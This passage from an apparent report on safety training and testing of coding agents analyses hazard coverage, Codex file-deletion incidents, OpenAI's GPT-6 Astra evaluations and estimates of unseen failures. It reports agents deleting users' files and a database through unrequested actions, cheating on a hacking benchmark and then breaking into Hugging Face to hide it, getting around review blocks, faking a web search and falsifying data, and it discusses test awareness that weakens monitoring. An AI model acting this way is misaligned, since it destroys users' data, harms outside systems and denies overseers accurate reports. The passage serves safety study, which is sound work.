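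A catch-all stratum can help a little. If the developer fills it with natural tasks, 40,000 episodes would include about 40 with the omitted hazard, or five scenarios at eight rollouts each. These episodes help only if the grader detects the damage. If a model generates the ordinary tasks instead, the hazard may never appear, because a simulated home directory contains something of value only if someone puts it there.

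### Training against one way of losing data

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that simple instructions to a coding agent, such as "clean the folder", can hide operations that destroy data. It had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt such operations when they came across the user's edits.

OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. This user made edits during the rollout that conflicted with the agent's work, and OpenAI rewarded the agent if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. It then built a test of whether the agent preserved the user's changes.

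The risk OpenAI described covers a whole category of harm, the deletion or corruption of data, but its described training covers only one way of causing that harm.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on the overwrite test, so even this part of the problem remained. The test is deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't mean Sol overwrites users' work in 17% of ordinary tasks. The smaller versions, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution, which may explain part of GPT-5.5's higher score of 0.88.

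Within days of GPT-5.6's release in July 2026, users reported larger losses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the kind a live service depends on. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) links that loss to destructive tests that the agent ran without being asked. Neither loss began with a conflict over the user's edits.

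Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, blamed a mix-up between a temporary directory and the user's home directory. That could explain the deleted home directories, but not a database lost to tests the user hadn't requested. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Sottiaux added that the deletions mostly happened without auto-review, a feature in which another model checks risky commands before they run.

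OpenAI's first response concerned the product. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI revised its documentation to steer users towards safer permission settings, and promised extra safeguards and a post-mortem. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent* reports that OpenAI later changed Codex so that it checks the target of a deletion before carrying it out, and so that users can no longer switch on full access by accident.

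There is less evidence about new training. A short automated summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, lists reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour among OpenAI's remedies. It doesn't describe the scenarios or how often they were used in training. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card update dated 6 August, states that Codex still used the July versions of the models. So any new protection in the first few weeks probably came from the software around the model.

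### A missing group, weak training or a faulty product

OpenAI hasn't published its full set of training environments, so outsiders can't check whether any put a valuable home directory at risk, but there are reasons to suspect few did. An agent that mistakes the user's directory for its own temporary one doesn't see a conflict with anyone's edits, so practice at preserving edits may not help. Training could also have hidden the hazard, because Codex's default sandbox limits changes to the project folder, and an agent that practised under those settings couldn't have deleted anything outside it.

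But the hazard wasn't new. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* reported that a user of GPT-5.3-Codex had lost the contents of a drive during a clean-up of temporary folders. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of a later model described losing about 700 gigabytes after asking it to remove unnecessary files from one project. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-5.6 release had also turned up the case of the wrong virtual machines. If OpenAI responded to such cases with new training scenarios, they were too few or too narrow to prevent the July deletions.

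The product clearly contributed as well. A sandbox would have confined most of the damage to one folder, and Vaughan argues from these incidents that sandboxing was never optional. But a permission setting can't explain why the model chose the wrong directory. The problem isn't limited to Codex either, as Tom's Hardware reported a similar loss with an Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

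The evidence most strongly suggests that there was a gap within a category OpenAI had already named, and that the product settings determined how much damage followed. OpenAI could test this by counting the training scenarios in which the agent could reach valuable files outside its project. If there were none, the group was missing, and more episodes with conflicting edits would probably not have filled the gap. If there were hundreds, the training was too weak, and a higher sampling rate or a better reward might have helped.

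A broad label can hide this kind of gap. If a developer has one stratum for "data loss" and fills its quota with scenarios about conflicting edits, data loss will be recorded as fully covered even though the agent has never practised checking which directory it is about to delete.

### Does safe behaviour carry over?

A developer wouldn't need to list every hazard if the agent learned a general habit, such as checking what it is about to destroy. OpenAI aimed for something similar when it trained GPT-6 Astra on varied examples of how its written principles apply in practice, to develop judgement that "generalizes to new situations".

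OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't explain how the tests related to training. Six days later, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to explain this. The table shows three of the tests, with both models at their highest reasoning effort.

| What the model does wrong | Relation to Astra's training | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
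|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a block by auto-review | OpenAI built the test after training | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI built the test after training | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | No matching training environments, but penalties for cheating elsewhere | 55.4% | 0% |

The last test follows an incident that Fortune describes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's agents cheated on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cover up the cheating. For the new test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack.

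Sol's score depends on the version of the test. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48%, the main part of the system card gives 55.4%, and a later run on an updated version gives 59.6%. Astra scored zero each time. It solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately, so it had many opportunities to cheat after failing.

OpenAI states that it didn't build training environments to imitate this test or the incident. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, so the result is evidence that Astra's training against cheating generalised to an unfamiliar setting.

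However, a new test doesn't necessarily contain a new kind of hazard. All three tests measure whether the agent stays within its limits, which OpenAI had trained Astra to do. They may therefore show transfer to new scenarios within a listed stratum, which is easier than transfer to an unlisted one.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment either. OpenAI changed many things between Sol and Astra, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell from the difference in scores which change helped, or how much safety training on one hazard improved behavior on another.

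Even taken at face value, the improvement could still leave serious harm. Astra's rate of ignoring warnings was 70% lower than Sol's. In the numerical example, the same reduction would cut the harm from the omitted tasks from 2.0 to about 0.6 units per task, which is as much as all the listed strata combined caused before training.

#### Averages and zeros

Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol on the replayed coding tasks, and mild flags also fell, from 19.46% to 13.62% of tasks. These tasks came from employees' real work, so they cover a wider range of situations than the purpose-built tests.

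The improvement wasn't uniform. Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. GPT-6 Sol, a sibling model that OpenAI added to the card later, had 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol but more flags for data exfiltration. A developer who saw only the totals would miss the groups that had worsened.

A measured rate of zero needs similar caution. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of tasks when it had no written policy on asking for approval, and in none when it had one. The same model deleted users' home directories when it had full access to their computers. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's zero on the planted targets doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

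Longer work may also expose failures that short tests miss. OpenAI tested "dots", always-on agents that use Astra, on chains of related tasks whose permissions changed along the way. None of the agents caused a severe breach, but the share of samples with a moderate breach rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten.

#### When the model suspects a test

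Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If this awareness made Astra behave better, the results would overstate its safety in real use. OpenAI looked separately at tasks where neither model showed this awareness. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly expressed suspicion doesn't account for the difference.

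Unexpressed suspicion is harder to rule out in Astra than in Sol because Astra has much more control over its written reasoning. For reasoning of about the same length, Astra followed instructions on how to write its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This doesn't show that Astra hides its suspicions, but the absence of suspicion from the text is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model has none.

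Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised a test and the evaluation lasted only three days.

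The UK's AI Security Institute built a test closer to the Hugging Face incident. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

These results make the zero on OpenAI's own test harder to interpret, because the two set-ups are so similar. Astra seems to follow a stated limit much more reliably than one it has to infer, and an unlisted hazard is unlikely to come with a stated limit. However, the Institute's result may overstate the danger, because Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, which may have made it more willing to attack.

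#### The argument that OpenAI patched known cases

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI mainly trained away the failures it already knew about, since the improvement was largest on tests related to those failures. The rate fell to zero on the test based on the Hugging Face incident. It also fell from 52% to 0% on a test of whether agents obey improper instructions on a message board, a risk that OpenAI had studied after the same incident. On broader tests, serious flags fell by about half, and bad outcomes in simulated workplaces fell from 8.0% to 3.0% with the approval policy in place.

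OpenAI's account of its training gives a partial answer. OpenAI says it did not build environments to match the planted-target test, and it built two other tests only after training had ended. Results also improved greatly in areas less closely connected to the incident. Without the approval policy, bad outcomes in the simulated workplaces fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, and the rate at which the agent weakened security settings fell from 8.1% to zero.

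The pattern could also arise without any patching. A narrow test has one clear violation, so a single change in behaviour can bring the violation rate to zero. A broad test mixes many hazards, some ambiguous, so its rate will rarely fall that far. The size of the reductions therefore can't settle the dispute.

OpenAI's general practice starts from known cases. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the company said it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. A reward hack is a way to earn reward that the trainers didn't intend. Patching these hacks stops training from rewarding the behaviour, but a developer can patch only the hacks that someone has noticed.

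### Leaving a whole category out of training

A better test removes one category from training, keeps everything else the same and measures how the agent handles the missing category. OpenAI did something similar with jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model give forbidden help. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, and Astra had high refusal rates on these tests. But this withholds a source of attacks rather than a category, so Astra could still have seen the subjects, such as biological weapons, in training.

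Two of the agent studies discussed earlier come closer. They make it possible to calculate how much of the benefit of direct practice an agent gets without it:

carry-over = (score without the category − score before training) / (score with the category − score before training)

A value of 1 means that practice with the category adds nothing, and 0 means that the other training didn't help. The table shows the values calculated from the published scores. The last column uses the earlier numerical example, assuming that direct practice would cut the harm from the omitted tasks by 90%, as in the listed strata.

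| Study | Category left out | Carry-over | Total harm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Types of harm | About 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Sha and colleagues, smaller model | Malicious tools | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| Sha and colleagues, larger model | Malicious tools | 0.12 | 1.85 |
| Sha and colleagues, larger model, public test | Attacks hidden in tool results | Below 0 | More than 2.06 |

The range is too wide for a developer to assume that caution will carry over. In the last row, training on other threats left the agent more vulnerable than it was with no safety training.

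The kind of category that was missing may explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues left out certain harms, but the same simulator still produced the situations, and an agent that had learned to pause before an irreversible action could apply that habit to any of them. Sha and colleagues left out a source of danger. Their agents had learned to look for bad intentions in the user's request, which helps little when the request is harmless but the tool is malicious. The older ToolAlign training had a similar weakness. The studies also used different models and training methods, so this explanation is tentative.

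If it is right, a missing risk source is more dangerous than a missing type of harm. Although the harm was familiar, the deleted home directories would be a hard case for carry-over, because the danger came from the agent's own mistake about a location, while the known training scenarios involved changes made by someone else.

A developer can measure carry-over for their own agent by leaving out one stratum at a time and retraining. With 50 strata this takes 50 extra training runs, so it makes sense to start with a few that differ in risk source. The result will probably overestimate carry-over to hazards that nobody has listed. The same people wrote all the strata, often with the same tools and graders, so a removed stratum is likely to resemble the remaining ones more than an unforeseen hazard would.

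## Finding missing groups and redrawing the boundaries

An agent's caution may not carry over to hazards its developers didn't foresee, so they need ways to find out what the strata leave out. The simplest is to reserve some episodes for ordinary tasks drawn at random.

### A reserve of ordinary tasks

So far, the catch-all stratum has held whatever the labeller didn't place elsewhere. It works better as a reserve drawn from all ordinary use, regardless of label, because it also picks up hazards that the labeller put in the wrong stratum. A task can then enter training through either the reserve or its own stratum, so the developer has to add the two rates when calculating importance weights. As with the smoothed mixture above, a reserve of a tenth of all episodes keeps every weight at 10 or below.

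In a run of 50,000 episodes, that reserve is 5,000. The table shows how likely those episodes are to reveal a hazard that no stratum contains. The last column assumes the agent fails in 20% of its encounters with the hazard.

| How often the hazard occurs | Chance of meeting it, eight rollouts per task | Chance of meeting it, one rollout per task | Chance of at least one failure, one rollout per task |
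|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 99.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 39% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 5% | 1% |

Rollout groups are a poor way to search for new hazards, because a developer learns nothing about other disks from eight attempts on one. A developer could instead run each reserved task once and add seven more rollouts only if the first looks suspicious, but a task with a single rollout gives GRPO no training signal.

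Even with single rollouts, the reserve mostly reveals fairly common omissions. The developer would need about 150,000 tasks, three times the whole training run, for a 95% chance of sampling at least one failure from the 1-in-10,000 hazard, and the grader would still have to detect it.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A released agent handles far more tasks than a training run contains, so incident reports can reveal hazards that the reserve misses. They also give a rough idea of how much is still unseen. The method comes from ecology. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considered a random sample of N animals and asked how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. His answer, based on a formula that he credits to Alan Turing, is approximately

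n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of species that appear exactly once in the sample.

To see why, suppose species i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the population. It appears exactly once among N animals with probability N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding these up over all species and dividing by N gives the expected value of n₁/N:

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

Each term is the chance that the first N − 1 animals all belong to other species and the next one belongs to species i. The sum is therefore the chance that the Nth animal belongs to a species not seen among the first N − 1. When N is large, adding one more animal to the sample barely changes this chance.

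The same formula works for incidents. If 2,000 independent reports contain 14 types of incident that appear exactly once, about 0.7% (14/2,000) of future reports will be of a type nobody has reported yet.

Good's more general formula estimates that types seen exactly r times together make up about (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / N of the population. If five types appear exactly twice in the 2,000 reports, the 14 types seen once should account for about 2 × 5/2,000, or 0.5%, of future reports. Adding the 0.7% expected from unseen types (14/2,000), about 1.2% of future reports will be of a type with at most one earlier example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a threshold of this sort to measure how well data covers the conditions a machine-learning system will meet in use. A threshold makes sense for training too, because a stratum with one known example is almost as poorly covered as a stratum with none.

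#### Species of program behaviour

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to software testing. He tested a widely used image library with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program randomly altered inputs. He counted each distinct path through the code as a species, and treated paths that crashed the program as separate species from those that didn't. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crashes, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million.

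These figures are also upper limits on the chance of a crash, because a first crash would count as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives this as a general rule for tests that have found no errors. An agent developer could estimate a similar limit before any incident has happened by counting types of situation, such as each combination of a command and the kind of file it affects. The limit would be loose, since most new situations are harmless.

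The same counts can be used to estimate how many types are missing. A common formula is n₁²/(2n₂), which gives about 20 unseen types for the incident reports. It is safer to treat this as a minimum. Böhme's counts at 24 hours implied about 107 undiscovered paths, but the fuzzer found roughly 300 more over the next six days.

#### What the estimate assumes

The 0.7% is a share of reports rather than tasks, and it leaves out failures that users never notice. It also assumes that the reports are a random, independent sample. If a widely shared post prompted another 1,000 people to report the same deletion, the estimate would fall to 14/3,000, or about 0.5%, even though nobody had learned anything about other hazards.

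The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that grouping text by shared words leaves paraphrases in separate groups, which increases the number of groups seen only once and therefore raises the estimate. A developer who treats every deleted folder as its own type will conclude that almost everything is still unseen. The more dangerous mistake is to file every report under a broad label such as "data loss", which gives an estimate near zero.

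Fourteen is also a small count. If it varies by chance as such counts usually do, the plausible range is about 0.3% to 1.1%. A guarantee that holds for any mix of types is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a result by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 2,000 reports and 95% confidence, this is 11.4 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit is about 12%.

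The estimate's most important limitation is that it doesn't measure severity. The 0.7% adds 0.07 units of harm per report if each unseen incident causes 10 units, but 70 if each causes 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) notes that no sampling method can solve this problem if the possible harm has no limit, because an event too rare to detect could still account for most of the total harm.

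#### Deciding when to stop looking

A developer who recalculates the estimate every day and stops at the first low value will often stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues derive a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some threshold u. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each test by

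1 + λ(u − Z)

where Z is 1 if the test revealed a new type of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is u or higher, the bets don't favour the developer, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u.

With u = 1% and λ = 1, this takes 302 consecutive tests without a new type of failure, and a single new type removes 99% of the wealth. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so the burst of new failure types at the beginning of testing reduces the wealth less.

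The team tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%. When a cheap, imperfect labeller judged most of the sessions, the method needed reliable labels for only 896, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943. The fine categories probably made the task harder, but a developer who wants to show that this chance is below 1% should still expect to need many more sessions.

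### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Reports and session logs describe the model that produced them, and a new model can fail in new ways. OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which the new model answers a random sample of past conversations, is designed to find such failures before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe three steps that follow once the new model has written its responses:

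1. Run an automated audit that searches the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
2. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind on the list, and count how often each occurs.
3. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The audit is most useful for finding missing groups. Its main success so far is detecting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a web search. The behaviour first emerged in GPT-5.1 Thinking, so a list of misbehaviour drawn up from the previous model's conversations would not have included it. When Williams and colleagues later replayed those conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

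This is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others. Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 real conversations with a later model, GPT-5.4, and found nothing new. They assumed that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds of behaviour to find. Under those assumptions, they can rule out with 95% confidence any new kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 200,000 conversations would appear only three or four times in a sample this size, and the audit could easily miss it.

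#### How accurate the forecasts are

The typical error factor was 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who used the forecast as a stratum share would have given the behaviour far too little weight.

Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5. To measure this source of error for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The resulting rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

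The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they were closer to the real rate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases that matter to a developer looking for changes.

#### Simulating the tools

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and online services, so OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. To make the imitation realistic, OpenAI gives this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to online services.

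Williams and colleagues tested the simulation's realism on sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. A judge model compared the real continuation of a session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. In the same kind of test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge picked the resampled version 42% of the time. That judge was a newer model, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the simulation had become less realistic.

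A realistic simulation can still miss a new hazard. New hazards often appear when the new model does something very different from the old one, and the original session is less helpful in those cases. For example, if the old model never touched the user's home directory, the session contains no record of what was in it. The tool simulator then has to generate the contents, and it may not include any files that would matter if they were lost.

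Replaying old traffic also has an undercoverage problem, because the chosen conversations can leave hazards out. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.6 Sol found no new classes of misbehaviour, but within days of the release users reported the deleted home directories. These findings are consistent because the audit used ChatGPT conversations and the deletions happened in Codex. OpenAI separately simulated coding work using its employees' sessions, but employees may set up their computers differently from customers.

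For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions use stratified sampling and replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong. This would help in known strata, but the developer would still need random conversations to find unknown strata.

### Adding categories from incidents and from papers

A developer who suspects that groups are missing needs a way to identify them. Two studies from 2026 extended the list of hazards, one using mainly users' complaints and the other using published research.

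In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those. The researchers also selected 185 papers from a pool of 68,816. They drew up a first list of failures from the papers, then revised it as they read the issues, adding new types and merging similar ones. They ended up with 33 types of risk in seven groups.

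More than 65% of the incidents arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, a pattern largely missing from the earlier papers. The most common problems were ignoring the user's constraints, destructive operations, getting around authorisation, and deception. In one case, which involved no attacker, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database without checking the price. The task appeared to have succeeded, but six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 instead of about $30.

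Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity. Severe failures are probably overrepresented in this sample, because people are more likely to report a lost database than a badly named variable. The figures also can't be used to estimate stratum shares, since nobody knows how many tasks produced the 547 incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas gave many incidents more than one label, so a developer would have to choose a main label for each before using the types as strata.

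Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, automated the work. Their system, VERA, keeps separate lists of harmful outcomes, attack methods and environments. A language model searches for papers, extracts candidate concepts and applies one of four operations to each list:

- create a category, if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it
- update an existing category with new evidence
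- merge two categories that describe the same thing in different words
- delete a category that has lost all its evidence

The model then looks for thinly covered areas and writes new search queries until it has used up its search budget. Feng and colleagues ended up with 124 risk categories. The incident study has 33 types, but the two lists divide risks at different levels of detail, so the higher count isn't evidence that VERA found more hazards.

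The five-source rule keeps the list from filling with near-duplicates, but it also delays the addition of new hazards. If only one user has lost a home directory, the case can't get its own category until other sources describe something similar. A developer could drop the rule for severe incidents and open a new stratum after a single credible report. Feng and colleagues suggest that the same process could also read databases of security flaws and vendors' warnings, which would shorten the delay.

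The two methods miss different scenarios. VERA's tests concentrate on attackers who control the user's messages or alter tool results, so a developer who relied on them alone might build many strata for prompt injection and none for expensive cloud services. The GitHub incidents mostly come from harmless requests, and complaints like these leave out attacks that nobody has yet carried out and damage that users haven't noticed. It makes sense to use both methods, and to give more weight to incidents when the agent mainly does ordinary work for its own user.

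### Splitting and merging strata

Adding categories freely would soon make it impossible to compare one version of a training set or test with the next. *AgentDoG 1.5* limits this problem by keeping its three axes (risk source, failure mode and harm) fixed and changing only the categories within them. It adds a category when the existing ones don't cover a risk, such as the destructive changes that Codex can make to a workspace. It also narrows or clarifies existing categories for a new setting. For a coding agent, for example, the category for failing to check a tool's output now specifically includes failing to check test results and build logs.

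Developers can then still compare results along each axis, such as the proportion of failures in an old and a new agent that began with a corrupted tool output. But if a category keeps its name when its definition changes, its scores are easy to misread because they may cover different cases. Version numbers on the definitions would make such changes visible.

#### An example of a split

Suppose a developer has one stratum for data loss, which accounts for 1% of use. All of its scenarios involve conflicting edits, and the agent fails in 2% of them. After a report of a deleted home directory, the developer splits the stratum into "conflicting edits" and "wrong location".

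The developer can't estimate the new strata's shares of use from the training scenarios, because none involved a wrong location. Instead, the developer takes a random sample of 1,000 real tasks from the old stratum and finds that 100 could lead the agent to delete from the wrong place. The developer therefore moves a tenth of the old share, or 0.1% of use, to the new stratum, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. The two shares must still add up to 1%. If the developer had found these tasks in the "no hazard" stratum, the new stratum's share would have to be subtracted from that stratum's share.

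Losing a home directory is worse than losing a few edits, so the developer gives it a severity weight of 1,000 instead of 100. The table splits the old budget of 5,000 episodes among the strata in proportion to share times weight. The failure rate for the new stratum comes from a fresh test.

| Stratum | Share of use | Severity weight | Failure rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: data loss | 1.0% | 100 | 2% | 5,000 |
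| After: conflicting edits | 0.9% | 100 | 2% | 2,368 |
| After: wrong location | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% | 2,632 |

The measured failure rate for data loss as a whole rises from 2% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, although the agent hasn't changed. Expected harm rises from 0.02 to 0.218 units per task, almost 11 times as much. If the next model scored 3%, it would look worse than the old published figure of 2%, although it had improved from 3.8%.

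The developer can fix the comparison by running the old model on the new stratum as well. If the old test had included some wrong-location scenarios, the developer could just re-sort the stored results, but it included none. Developers therefore need to keep old models available for testing for as long as they want to compare results.

The fresh test matters because failures can cluster by chance. Suppose a developer divides a stratum into 20 subgroups, runs 50 independent scenarios in each, and the true failure rate is 2% everywhere. The chance that at least one subgroup will show a failure rate of 8% or more is still about 30%. A developer who splits off that subgroup and relies on the original result will overestimate its failure rate and allocate too many episodes to it.

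#### Merging, and keeping a fixed point

Old results are easier to carry over when strata are merged. If two strata have shares of 0.3% and 0.1% and failure rates of 4% and 8%, the combined rate is (0.3 × 4% + 0.1 × 8%)/0.4 = 5%. A simple average would give 6% because it puts too much weight on the smaller stratum. The developer can make the weighted calculation for every earlier model. Storing the original labels after a merge is worthwhile because the developer can't separate the two groups again without them.

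For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment because they overlapped. It applied the usual remedy, reporting scores for four earlier models alongside the three new ones, but warned readers not to compare these scores with those from earlier cards, since policies, graders and data had changed. The remedy has limits, and changes to OpenAI's simulation method caused a bigger problem. OpenAI could no longer check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release.

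Redrawing the strata doesn't affect the overall failure rate on the reserve of ordinary tasks, because the developer draws those tasks without using their labels. The developer can therefore compare an old model with a new one by running both on the same 5,000 tasks with the same grader. If the failure rate is around 2%, the standard error of each model's rate is about 0.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether everyday behaviour has become noticeably worse, but much too coarse to detect a change in a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.
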